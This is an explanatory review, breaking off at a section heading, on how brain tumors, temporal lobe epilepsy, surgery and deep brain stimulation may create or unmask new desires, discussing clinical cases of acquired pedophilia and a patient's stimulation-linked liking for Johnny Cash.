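# Tumors, epilepsy and brain stimulation that create new desires in ordinary adults

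## How the brain produces wants, and what tumors, seizures and electrodes do to it

Some adults begin to want something new after developing a brain tumor or epilepsy that starts in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, or after receiving electrical pulses from an electrode implanted in the brain. They may be drawn to gambling, sex, shopping or religious devotion, sometimes having shown no sign of the interest before. In one well-known case, a man with a tumor in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, showed sexual interest in children, apparently for the first time. Most clinicians accept that such changes in behavior occur, but they disagree about which part of wanting has changed.

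### Desire, urge, act and belief

A desire is a lasting pull toward some object or state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically she will make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, enjoy the thought of tea, keep thinking about it, and see it as a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is the desire itself. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Others say desire is essentially about pleasure, and Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists a third theory, on which desires are whatever lets a creature learn from reward. The dispute matters less here than the fact that these effects usually occur together but can occur separately in a disturbed brain.

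An urge is a push toward doing something now. Desires last longer. Someone may want new skates for two or three months while thinking of them only occasionally, which philosophers call a standing desire. Urges can also arise without a conscious desire. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel or another for salt water. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge call this kind of pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind and could name it.

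A person's actions are poor evidence of their desires, though in many case reports they are most of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if any tendency to act counted as a desire, a woman who stutters would have a desire to stutter. Even a deliberate act doesn't show how long the person has had the desire behind it.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in "direction of fit", because a belief succeeds if it matches the world and a desire succeeds if the world comes to match it. But beliefs can also produce desires. Someone who wants one thing, and comes to believe that a second thing would help to get it, will normally start to want the second thing as a means. So a man who concludes from a strange experience that God has given him a task may begin to want to pray and preach, without any change in what he wants for its own sake. To other people, this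 could look exactly like a new desire to pray and preach for their own sake.

The effect of a desire on action can vary while the desire itself stays equally strong. A parent's readiness to act for a child's good changes with mood and tiredness, but it would be odd to conclude that a sleepy parent wants the child's good less. It can be similarly unclear whether a patient who starts to gamble at sixty wants to gamble more than before, or wants it just as much but no longer holds back.

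### What each part of the brain contributes

No single brain structure produces a person's desires. The orbitofrontal cortex comes up most often in the tumor cases, but its function is disputed. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes two leading theories. One is that the region represents how much each option is worth. For instance, neurons there respond to an odor that goes with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has had enough of that juice. The other theory is that the region holds a map of the current task, showing the situation one is in (standing at the curb, say), the available actions, and where each is likely to lead.

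Experiments on monkeys with lesions, or areas of damaged tissue, bear on both. Monkeys with lesions in the central part of the region still learn normally which object goes with which food. But after eating their favorite food until they are full, they tend to keep choosing the object paired with it, whereas healthy monkeys switch. The damaged monkeys fail to drop an old want, which is different from acquiring a new one.

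Neuroscientists long believed that the same region also holds back unsuitable actions, and recent work supports this. *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes rats trained to stop or change a response on cue. When the experimenters used light to disrupt excitatory neurons in the region, the rats' inhibitory control got worse. A lesion here might therefore change what seems worth having, weaken restraint, or do both, and a scan of where the damage is can't show which.

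The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, helps attach significance to things. Together with the ventral striatum, a reward-related region that includes the nucleus accumbens, it supports the learned tendency to approach cues that accompany rewards, according to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. Robinson and Berridge report that when experimenters stimulated a rat's amygdala each time it encountered sugar, the rat came to pursue sugar and ignore cocaine. Pairing the stimulation with cocaine produced the reverse. Rats that received the stimulation while touching an electrified rod returned to it repeatedly, even climbing a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt. Experimenters can therefore choose what a rat wants by choosing what to pair with the stimulation. A tumor's effects are not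 timed to encounters with a particular object, so this result probably can't be applied directly to the human cases.

The hippocampus, next to the amygdala, is essential for forming new memories of events. The wider temporal lobe helps recognize objects and people. Disturbance in this area can cause sudden fear or a false sense of familiarity.

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and is involved in sexual behavior. It links a person's wants to the state of the body. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness largely through the hypothalamus, crave food constantly even when obese, and food cues strongly activate their reward circuits just after a meal.

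Those reward circuits depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into the nucleus accumbens and neighboring areas. For decades most researchers took dopamine to be the brain's pleasure signal. Robinson and Berridge's case against this began with rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in these areas. The animals never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Yet when a sweet solution reached their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. They still liked sweetness and had stopped "wanting" it. Human studies point the same way: lowering dopamine reduces how much people say they want a reward, and leaves alone how much they say they like it. (Dopamine also serves as a teaching signal, for which there is a simple learning equation.)

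The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls gives less weight to the split between wanting and liking. He holds that the same reward normally accounts for both the effort to get something and the pleasure of having it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the split as a departure from the norm that appears mostly when something interferes artificially with dopamine. This disagreement matters less here, because drugs for Parkinson's disease interfere artificially with dopamine, and electrodes near the reward circuits may too.

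The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure that helps to stop or delay actions. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) explains its role with a standard model of decision-making, in which evidence for each option builds up over time and the person acts once it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes choices slower but more accurate, and the subthalamic nucleus helps to raise it when a choice is hard. In one experiment, patients with Parkinson's disease judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting while an electrode in the nucleus delivered short bursts of stimulation. Only bursts between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared abolished the usual extra caution on difficult trials.

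Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus reliably makes people act sooner, but there is little evidence that it makes them reckless. It usually doesn't change how they choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* reports that 15 patients took fewer risks in a card gambling task when researchers stimulated the nucleus on the right side.

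### How the disturbances differ

A tumor is a growing mass of cells that can destroy the tissue it invades, squeeze tissue that is still alive, cause swelling around itself, and trigger seizures by irritating the nearby cortex. Squeezed tissue may work again once a surgeon removes the tumor, but destroyed tissue does not grow back. Tumors can grow for months or years before anyone notices them, so it is much harder than with a stroke to tell whether a change in behavior began before or after the disease.

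A lesion stops the damaged area from doing its job and also affects the regions connected to it. Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022) point out in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization* that the effect on a connected region depends on the connection. A region that has lost an excitatory input may become less active, while one that has lost an inhibitory input may become more active. Damage in one place could therefore, in principle, increase wanting by making another region more active.

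A seizure is a burst of excessive, synchronized firing by large groups of neurons. It begins when excitation exceeds inhibition, and most seizures end on their own within seconds or minutes. In temporal lobe epilepsy, the burst starts in or near the amygdala and hippocampus, so the tissue that marks things as significant is active throughout the seizure without an outside cause.

Repeated seizures can also leave lasting changes, through some of the mechanisms that store memories. Connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger, and receptors that respond to inhibitory signals withdraw from the cell surface. *The cumulative impact of seizures* (Gustin, Gholipour and Peters, 2026) argues that each seizure in this way makes the next more likely. Its first author works for the drug company Neurelis, and the review argues for treating seizures aggressively, but imaging has also shown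 signs of acute damage to the hippocampus in 22 of 191 children after prolonged seizures with fever, and in none of 96 in a comparison group. In long-standing temporal lobe epilepsy, neurons die, scar tissue forms and surviving cells sprout misdirected connections, according to the review *Epilepsy*. A new preoccupation in someone with epilepsy could therefore come from the seizures themselves, from a circuit that years of seizures have reshaped, or from whatever caused the epilepsy.

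When drugs don't help, surgeons treat some patients by cutting the tissue out, which is called resection. The standard operation for temporal lobe epilepsy removes the amygdala, the hippocampus and the front of the temporal lobe. According to *Beyond the Focus*, about 70 percent of patients are free of seizures after a year, but only half of those stay so in the long run. Resection permanently removes both a source of abnormal firing and tissue that was doing useful work between seizures, so if a patient's wants change afterwards, either loss could be the cause.

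In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places an electrode in a small target deep in the brain and connects it to a pulse generator under the skin. Common targets are the subthalamic nucleus for Parkinson's disease and the nucleus accumbens or its surroundings for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The generator typically delivers more than a hundred pulses a second, each lasting 30 to 200 millionths of a second, and clinicians can adjust the pulses' rate, duration and strength.

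Researchers puzzled for years over how the pulses affect neurons, because the clinical effect resembles that of destroying the target while the physics suggests excitation. Both views are partly right, since in many targets the cell bodies near the electrode fall quiet while the fibers leading to and from them fire in time with the pulses. One influential idea is that this regular firing masks the region's normal signals, creating an "informational lesion" that leaves the tissue in place. Neumann, Steiner and Milosevic (2023), in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of deep brain stimulation across spatiotemporal resolutions*, conclude that researchers have not generally agreed on a single mechanism and that the effects vary with the target and the settings.

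DBS has a great advantage as evidence because doctors can turn it off to see whether its effects stop, which they can't do with a tumor. Shea, Feigen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of DBS*, describe an early case, a 39-year-old woman who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than 20 years. Her anxiety and obsessive thoughts lifted almost at once when stimulation began, and the relief disappeared when it stopped. Mood and anxiety often respond quickly, but obsessions and compulsions usually ease more slowly, which suggests that stimulation gradually remodels brain connections. Changes that took months to develop may not disappear as soon as stimulation stops.

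Brain tumors, epilepsy, resections and implanted electrodes rarely create new desires. Case reports can't supply a rate, since hardly anyone writes up the patient whose tastes stayed the same. There is better information for DBS of the subthalamic nucleus, after which Herz and colleagues describe impulse control disorders (harmful and unrestrained gambling, sex, shopping or eating) as relatively rare. Strong new urges are not rare with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors. Robinson and Berridge cite a figure suggesting that up to 45 percent of Parkinson's patients who take them may experience such urges.

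Clinicians and philosophers have explained the cases in five main ways. The tumor, seizure or stimulation may create a desire the person never had. It may remove an inhibition, so that the person acts on a desire they already had. It may increase wanting in general, while the person's habits and surroundings determine what they want. It may produce odd experiences, from which the person draws conclusions and then forms new aims. Finally, a change may be wrongly attributed to the disturbance when it has other causes, such as adjustment to life after a long illness or the way patients and families report what they see.

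## The view that damage or stimulation can create a new desire

The boldest of the five explanations is that a disturbance in the brain can make people want something they never wanted before. The argument for it rests mainly on timing. The interest first appears at about the time of the disturbance, often in middle age or later. It has a definite object, such as children or the songs of one country singer, so it doesn't look like a general increase in appetite. In the strongest cases, the behavior also fades when doctors remove the disturbance and returns if the disturbance returns.

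Most of the cases concern sexual behavior toward children. Clinicians speak of acquired pedophilia when sexual interest in children, or sexual acts toward them, first appear after a brain disorder. In *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021) use the term in its strong sense, writing that the condition arises "de novo", in people who never showed such an interest before. They infer that the disease is the cause because the behavior begins around the same time and recedes once doctors treat the disease.

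### The schoolteacher with a tumor

The best-known patient is a married 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who had a young stepdaughter. His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published his case in 2003. They reported that he had been strongly interested in pornography since adolescence but denied any earlier attraction to children. Swerdlow said, in a news story that LEAD Action News reprinted, that the man had "made it into his 40s without having any problem with this".

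CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* reports that in 2000 the man began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, concentrating on images of children and adolescents. He later told doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else. When he began making advances to his stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a 12-step program for sexual addiction because he couldn't stop asking for sexual favors, so he faced prison.

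The day before his sentencing he walked into an emergency room with a headache. He was thinking about suicide, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the nurses. He also had symptoms unrelated to sex. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he had trouble with his balance and with some movements, and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. His handwriting was illegible, and he had constructional apraxia, which is difficulty drawing or copying shapes. Burns and Swerdlow named this sign in the title of their report.

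A scan showed an egg-sized tumor that had displaced the right orbitofrontal cortex and was distorting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobe that is important for planning. So the disturbance was more widespread than short retellings of the case suggest. The trouble with balance, writing and bladder control also suggests this.

Surgeons removed the tumor within days. The man regained normal control of his body, and his sexual behavior faded. The judge let him try a Sexaholics Anonymous program. He completed it and eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later he developed a persistent headache and was secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumor had partly grown back. After a second operation his urges subsided again.

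This is good evidence that the tumor was causing the behavior. Fear of prison might explain why he improved the first time, but it can't easily explain why he relapsed after getting his family back, just as the tumor was regrowing. He also failed one treatment program while he had the tumor and succeeded in a similar one after it was removed. But Scarpazza and colleagues list medroxyprogesterone, a hormone that lowers testosterone, among his medications. If he was already taking it before the first operation, it hadn't been enough to stop him, though it may have helped him recover if he continued afterwards.

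It is less clear that the tumor created an attraction to children. CBS News and *From Neuroscience to Law* both describe the relapse as collecting pornography, and neither mentions children in describing it. His interest in pornography, unlike the rest of his behavior, went back to adolescence. The reversal is therefore best documented for a desire he already had, while the attraction to children is documented mainly for the first episode. During that episode he also pursued nurses and talked about his landlady, so his advances were not limited to children.

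Burns told a reporter, "It's possible the tumor released some pre-existing urges," and added that nobody knew. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, a later review, also says the man may have begun expressing an underlying orientation once the tumor weakened his impulse control.

### Two more tumors and an operation for epilepsy

Burns and Swerdlow's case was probably not the first reported to link damage in this region with pedophilia, though they believed it was, according to a University of Virginia news item. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) collects 64 cases of acquired pedophilia, including two men with frontal tumors whose doctors described their cases in the 1970s.

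A later case closely resembles the schoolteacher's. *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto, 2016) describes a 64-year-old pediatrician who was caught behaving sexually toward a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office. He had left the door wide open. He had been married for more than 40 years, his colleagues respected him, and he had no record of unusual sexual behavior. When police arrested him, he didn't seem to grasp how serious the matter was.

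His wife had noticed changes for about two years. He had become irritable, then began stealing postcards from museum shops, and one night he looked at pornography without caring whether she saw. Neurologists found that he had double vision and had lost his peripheral vision. A scan showed a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumor of the bone at the base of the skull. It measured four centimeters by three and pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and the point where the optic nerves cross. After surgeons removed it, all the symptoms receded, including the sexual urges.

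Sartori and colleagues propose that pressure on the hypothalamus changed the direction of the man's sexual interest, and that pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex left him unable to restrain the new interest. They argue that neither injury would have been enough alone, since many patients with frontal damage behave inappropriately toward adults but never approach a child. This is one of the most explicit versions of the creation view, and it explains why such cases are so rare.

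But the first half of the proposal is an inference from the tumor's location. Nobody measured the pediatrician's attractions before, during or after the illness, and his other new behavior (the stolen postcards, the adult pornography, the open door) looks like a loss of restraint. A better argument for a new desire is that he had worked with children for decades, apparently without a complaint. That record is hard to reconcile with a strong hidden interest, though it is compatible with a weak or well-controlled one.

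In *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia*, Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori (2018) rely even more heavily on timing. They describe a man in his sixties who behaved sexually toward a child outside a primary school. Parents said that he had behaved indecently at the school fence for a year and a half, but never before that. A year after the offense he became disoriented, and a scan showed a large meningioma, a tumor of the brain's lining, pressing on the right frontal and parietal lobes. Scarpazza and her co-authors call such a break with a person's past a "behavioral fracture", and they suggest that the man's behavior began when the tumor reached a critical size.

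There was no scan from the time the behavior began, so the main evidence that the tumor had reached a critical size by then is the behavior itself. Earlier, during the man's military service, his superiors had also received reports of his sexual comments to women. Nine months after surgeons removed the tumor, he still did badly on tests of inhibition, so his case lacks the clean recovery that makes the other two persuasive.

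Discover Magazine's *Brain Damage, Pedophilia, and the Law* recounts the case of the man who began using child pornography after epilepsy surgery. The neurologist Oliver Sacks published the case with two colleagues named Devinsky. The man's symptoms had begun long before the surgery, at 19, with attacks of déjà vu, eventually as many as 20 a day. Chest pains and breathlessness followed, and he sometimes heard a particular song as clearly as if it were playing in the next room. The cause was a ganglioglioma, a slow-growing tumor, in his right temporal lobe.

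His sexual behavior changed after a second operation on that lobe. At first he wanted more sex with his wife and masturbated more, and later he downloaded child pornography. He also began to overeat and became distractible. Together, these changes suggested Klüver-Bucy syndrome, which researchers first described in monkeys that had lost the front of both temporal lobes. The monkeys became fearless, put all sorts of objects in their mouths, and showed much more sexual behavior, sometimes toward unsuitable partners. When his doctors reported the case, the patient was 51 and in prison.

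Joyal lists no earlier pedophilic interest for this man, nor for the schoolteacher or the pediatrician. But the order of his symptoms doesn't favor a newly created attraction, because his desire for his wife rose first and his interest in children came later, when he was already hypersexual. His doctors suspected that the surgeons had removed tissue that normally inhibits other parts of the limbic system, the group of structures around the amygdala and hippocampus involved in emotion and motivation. Surgeons can't put that tissue back, so the case also can't show whether reversing the damage would end the attraction.

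### How doctors decide that a desire is new

Most specialists who publish cases of acquired pedophilia believe that the sexual interest is new. Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Acquired Pedophilia*, asked 13 of them to vote on a list of statements, and 12 agreed that the condition arises de novo, in people who have "never manifested pedophilic interests or urges before". All 13 had written up cases themselves, so the vote mostly reflects how they interpret their own evidence.

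The wording also matters, because a man who has never manifested an interest may still have had one. The same panel endorsed another statement that it is scientifically interesting to find out whether a patient had earlier interests he never acted on, so most of its members seem to regard the question as open in at least some cases. The panel adds that the answer isn't legally important, because courts should judge behavior. That may be right for courts, but the creation view depends on the answer.

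A history with no earlier sexual interest in children is stronger evidence when someone has searched it thoroughly. Mendez, Chow and colleagues (2000) searched more thoroughly than most in *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, which describes two patients. One was a 60-year-old former professor with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. He had been following children home from school for 18 months. The other was a 67-year-old artist with scarring in both hippocampi, who had gone to jail for molesting a 14-year-old boy. Both men had an underactive right temporal lobe. After a less thorough search, either could have been reported as a man whose interest in children began with his illness.

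The doctors then interviewed the families at length. The professor's relatives said that he had molested his son about 35 years earlier, but the son wouldn't discuss it, so the allegation is second-hand. The artist's estranged adult son said that his father had molested him 30 years earlier. Mendez, Chow and colleagues concluded that disease had probably unmasked an existing orientation. No one knows how many of the other patients would turn out to have similar histories if their families were interviewed this way.

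Base rates don't help much in deciding whether brain damage creates pedophilic interest or releases an interest that already existed. Scarpazza and colleagues put pedophilia at 3 to 5 percent of men. If damage only released existing interests, every patient would have to come from that minority and to have concealed his interest, often for decades. That seems improbable for a man chosen at random, but doctors write up these men because of what they did. If damage exposes hidden interests, the men who had them are the ones who will appear in the journals. Patrick Kelly, then chairman of neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, told CBS News that he had never seen a tumor turn someone into a pedophile. Such cases would be rare under both the release account and Sartori's theory of two coinciding injuries, so their rarity doesn't help much in choosing between them.

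### Can damage change the direction of sexual interest?

The creation view would gain support if damage in some places made sexual desire stronger while damage in others changed its object, and there is some evidence that this happens. *Hypersexuality or altered sexual preference following brain injury* (Miller, Cummings and colleagues, 1986) describes eight patients. Four became hypersexual after injuries to the inner base of the frontal lobes or to the diencephalon, the deep region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. The other four had injuries to limbic structures, and their sexual preferences changed.

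Each group had only four patients, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. It also fits poorly with Sartori and colleagues' theory, which attributes changes in sexual orientation to the hypothalamus, because in the 1986 series injury to the region containing the hypothalamus was associated with hypersexuality. Individual patients also tend not to fit neatly into the categories. A 50-year-old man in the series had a tumor of the hypothalamus and propositioned children in his neighborhood. According to Joyal, he also talked about sex almost continuously, lost his judgment about money and went bankrupt.

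*Pedophilic behavior from brain disease* (Mendez and Shapira, 2011) gives the classification that later writers cite most. It describes eight patients who first behaved sexually toward prepubescent children in middle or late life, as a neurological disorder developed. Five had little insight into their behavior or little concern about it, and tended to do badly on tests of frontal lobe function. Two others, who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease, understood their behavior and worried about it but were intensely hypersexual. Disease of the right temporal lobe and amygdala may have given some patients a more specific sexual preoccupation.

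Mendez and Shapira derive three mechanisms from this: disinhibition with frontal disease, hypersexuality with disease of deeper structures such as the hypothalamus, and sexual preoccupation with right temporal disease. Joyal describes the temporal mechanism as "a true modification of sexual interest", which would make it a clear example of a created desire, but then rejects this mechanism based on the 64 cases.

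Mendez and Shapira make a weaker claim, that brain disorders may "release a predisposition to sexual attraction for children", and they apply it to all three mechanisms, including the temporal one. Their caution makes sense because two of their eight patients were the professor and the artist, whose relatives had described abuse decades before. So the classification doesn't contain a category of new desires, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

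### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

A case from Amsterdam, in which a man developed a liking for Johnny Cash, is more useful for the creation view than any of the tumor cases, although much less was at stake. People have strong reasons to hide a sexual interest in children, so in all the sexual cases the desire may have been present but inhibited beforehand. A man who already liked Cash's songs at forty would have had little reason to hide it and could simply have bought the records.

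Mantione, Figee and Denys describe a patient, "Mr. B.", in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (2014). He was 59 and had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He hoarded, constantly sought reassurance, and feared uncertainty and anything illogical. He scored 33 out of 40 on the standard scale for the disorder, which counts as extremely severe, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of his brain, aimed at the nucleus accumbens.

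Within six weeks his anxiety and obsessions had begun to ease. His doctors had settled on 5 volts and 185 pulses a second, each presumably lasting 90 microseconds. (The paper gives 90 milliseconds, which is impossible because a new pulse started about every five milliseconds.) They then added cognitive behavioral therapy. Within six months his score on the obsessive-compulsive scale had fallen to 8. On separate scales, his anxiety had dropped from 18 to 4 and his depression from 14 to 2. He felt calm and confident, and called himself "Mr. B. II".

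Music had never mattered much to him. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, most of all, the Rolling Stones, and his taste hadn't changed in decades. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply affected. He looked for more of Johnny Cash's songs and was moved by the low, raw voice, especially in recordings from the 1970s and 1980s. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else without tiring of it. While the songs played, he would pace the room, feeling like the hero of a movie.

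When the stimulators ran down or accidentally went off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favorites.

Mantione and colleagues note that people usually form their musical tastes by early adulthood and keep them, so a sudden change at 60 is unusual. The exclusiveness of the new taste is even harder to explain as a general increase in wanting. The same group had earlier found that stimulation near this target restores the brain's response to rewards in obsessive-compulsive patients, which could explain why Mr. B. began to enjoy music in general. But he should then have enjoyed the Rolling Stones more too, and instead he stopped playing them.

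"A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the ..." considers whether Mr. B. had simply exchanged one obsession for another. It rejects this because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before playing it, and wasn't distressed when something prevented him from listening. It takes more seriously the possibility that his new confidence was responsible. Men often use music to build an image of themselves, and Cash's songs may have suited him better once he was confident than when he was anxious. He remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". On this explanation, the stimulation changed how he felt about himself, which led to the new taste. The return of his old tastes fits this explanation about as well, because his confidence presumably sank when the stimulation stopped.

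They also suggest that the accumbens might encode a musical preference by itself, even for music the person has never heard. Or stimulation might alter how the accumbens and the frontal cortex together process rhythm and pitch, the features Mr. B. singled out. A single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the researchers call part of their own reasoning highly speculative.

The most serious objection is that nobody ran a blinded test. Mr. B. believed that Cash and the stimulator belonged together, and a patient with his history would probably notice when his stimulator failed, because his anxiety would return. He might then have gone back to his old records because he felt like his old self, or because he expected to want them. According to the case report, he ignored Cash "unconsciously", but it doesn't explain how this was established, how often the stimulators failed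 or how long the gaps lasted. Such a test would have been easy to arrange. A technician could have switched the stimulation on and off on a schedule hidden from both Mr. B. and the person questioning him, while he rated songs by Cash, by the Rolling Stones and by singers he had never heard.

Even if Mr. B. had passed such a test, the electrode could have created only part of the new desire. It delivered the same pulses whatever was playing, so the signal was not specific to Johnny Cash, and he had lived with the stimulation for months before the radio happened to play "Ring of Fire". If the creation view is right, stimulation most likely made him newly responsive to some quality of the sound, perhaps the rhythm or the deep voice. He happened to hear that quality in Cash, but another baritone might have had the same effect.

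## The view that damage removes a brake

Nobody had been holding Mr. B. back from playing Johnny Cash, so the idea that stimulation removed a brake doesn't explain his case. It fits the men who had tumors much better. Most of them changed in several ways at once, and a growing number of researchers think their approaches to children were part of a wider disinhibition, a loss of the ability to hold back impulses of any kind.

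This view has two versions. In the hidden-desire version, the man had been attracted to children all along and kept it to himself until the damage took away his self-control. Supporters of the broken-filter version suggest that a healthy brain rules out most people as sexual targets (children, relatives, strangers on the street) before any attraction begins. They think the damage breaks this filter, so the man starts to respond to people he had never needed to resist.

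The two versions imply different histories. A man with a hidden desire should have had fantasies before the illness, and perhaps used pornography or abused someone, while a man whose filter broke should have no such history.

### What the 64 cases have in common

Joyal searched five databases, and the reference lists of the reports he found, for every case of acquired pedophilia published up to June 2021. He excluded reports with no evidence of brain damage, which left 64 cases in 29 publications. Only one patient was a woman. The behavior began at an average age of 52.8 years (standard deviation 15.6), whereas ordinary pedophilia usually emerges in adolescence or young adulthood.

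Most of these patients had begun to act impulsively in other ways. *Cognitive profiles of paedophilic behaviour* (Costa, Ronconi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 percent of the patients in Joyal's collection did so. A 50-year-old with damage low in the right frontal lobe shoplifted and could no longer manage money or hold a job. A man who had part of his right temporal lobe surgically removed became irritable and foul-mouthed and craved candy. Another man, who had multiple sclerosis, made advances to adult strangers and started chain-smoking.

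A new attraction to children wouldn't make a man shoplift or swear, but weakened restraint could. This is the main reason Joyal attributes the cases to disinhibition or hypersexuality and not to a real change of sexual interest. His evidence is weaker than the total of 64 cases suggests, though, because 24 of them come from a single 1947 report on men with encephalitis lethargica (an epidemic inflammation of the brain) or its after-effects. Joyal gives these men one shared entry, which lists outbursts, recklessness and self-injury but doesn't specify which man did what. The candy and the cigarettes could also be signs of a stronger appetite, with restraint intact.

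Joyal also checked whether the patients had been attracted to children before. Of the 26 whose reports covered this, five had shown such an interest and 21 (81 percent) had not.

This is awkward for the hidden-desire version, which would have to assume that all 21 had hidden an attraction from their families and then from their doctors. The broken-filter version has no such difficulty, because it assumes that they had nothing to hide. (Neither does the view that damage creates desires, so this figure can't decide between a broken filter and a created desire. The shoplifting and the swearing are better evidence on that.)

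Probably few of these histories were as thorough as the interviews with the families of the professor and the artist, and "no earlier interest" often seems to mean that the patient denied one or that his relatives knew of none. Joyal's count may also be slightly off. In his introduction he lists a report on two men with head injuries among the exceptions, but in his table he records both as having no earlier interest. Even if both men are exceptions, nearly three-quarters of the documented patients had no known earlier interest.

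Of the 26 patients with a documented sexual history, five (19 percent) had an earlier interest. Doctors may be readier to write down a sexual history when it is incriminating, which would inflate that figure. But even if none of the 38 undocumented patients had an earlier interest, the proportion would be 8 percent. MSD Manuals' *Pedophilic Disorder* gives an estimate of up to 3 percent for pedophilia among men, a little below the range that Scarpazza's group uses. An existing attraction therefore probably makes a man more likely to end up in this literature, and the hidden-desire version is probably right about a minority of cases.

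### Where a filter could fail

To explain how damage could have this effect, Joyal uses a model of sexual arousal developed mainly by the French researcher Serge Stoléru, which Joyal helped to update. Stoléru (2014), in *Reading the Freudian theory of sexual drives from a functional neuroimaging perspective*, bases the model on studies that scanned volunteers' brains while they looked at sexual and neutral pictures or films. In the model, arousal begins with an appraisal, in which the brain compares the person in view with stored references, or long-standing preferences formed during development. A match can lead to desire, emotion and bodily changes. Inhibition can act at three points in this process.

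At the earliest stage, inhibition keeps arousal from starting. Parts of the temporal cortex and part of the orbitofrontal cortex become less active as arousal develops. Stoléru infers that these regions normally suppress arousal and must become less active before it can build. Joyal links this early inhibition to the temporal cortex and the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

The next step devalues unsuitable people or settings, so that they lose their sexual relevance. Joyal and Stoléru place this step in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Stoléru's team first suspected this when they scanned patients with abnormally low sexual desire. The region stayed active while these patients looked at sexual images, but became less active in healthy volunteers.

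If arousal develops anyway, the brain can still keep the person from acting on it. This restraint depends on the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures involved in movement, and especially on one of them, the caudate nucleus.

A man who lost only the last of these controls would act on attractions he already felt, as the hidden-desire version holds. If blocking or devaluing failed, he would feel attractions he had never felt before, and he could truthfully tell his doctors they were new. So people who believe in a broken filter and people who believe in created desires can agree about what the patient experiences. They disagree about whether the damage added anything to his brain's responses or only took something away.

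Removing an inhibition can only release a response that already exists. If a man's stored references are all of adult women, a child shouldn't match them, with or without a filter. The broken-filter version therefore works only if most men have some faint, indiscriminate sexual responsiveness, too weak to count as a desire for anyone in particular. That may be true, but neither Joyal nor Stoléru demonstrates it.

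The scans are also indirect evidence, because a region becoming less active during arousal doesn't prove that it was suppressing arousal. Stoléru also cites patients who became hypersexual after temporal lobe damage, and includes the Virginia schoolteacher among them, though his tumor was frontal. So when Joyal uses the model to explain such cases, he is relying on a theory partly based on them.

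Researchers can more easily test whether the brain has a separate sexual filter. In *Putting out the blaze* (2019), Rodriguez-Nieto, Sack and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 healthy young men during three tasks. In the first, a test of general restraint, the men pressed a button when they saw one letter and held back when they saw another. In the second, they used a joystick to pull sexual pictures toward them or push them away. In the third, they had to ignore a sexual picture while responding to another picture. Ignoring a sexual picture normally slows people down when they must respond to a sexual picture next.

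General restraint mainly involved prefrontal regions and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Ignoring sexual pictures involved the orbitofrontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobe, while pushing them away was associated with unusually low activity near the front of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that a person could lose sexual inhibition but keep general self-control. However, the two sexual tasks measured individual differences poorly, with reliabilities of only 0.37 and 0.31. One frontal region was involved in both kinds of sexual inhibition, but its activity was unrelated to how well the men inhibited themselves.

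One patient in Joyal's collection, a 59-year-old man, might be an example of such a selective failure. His attention and planning were excellent, and he was impulsive only about sex. However, he had Parkinson's disease and was taking a dopamine agonist, which may have strengthened his desires without affecting any filter.

### Offenses without planning or concealment

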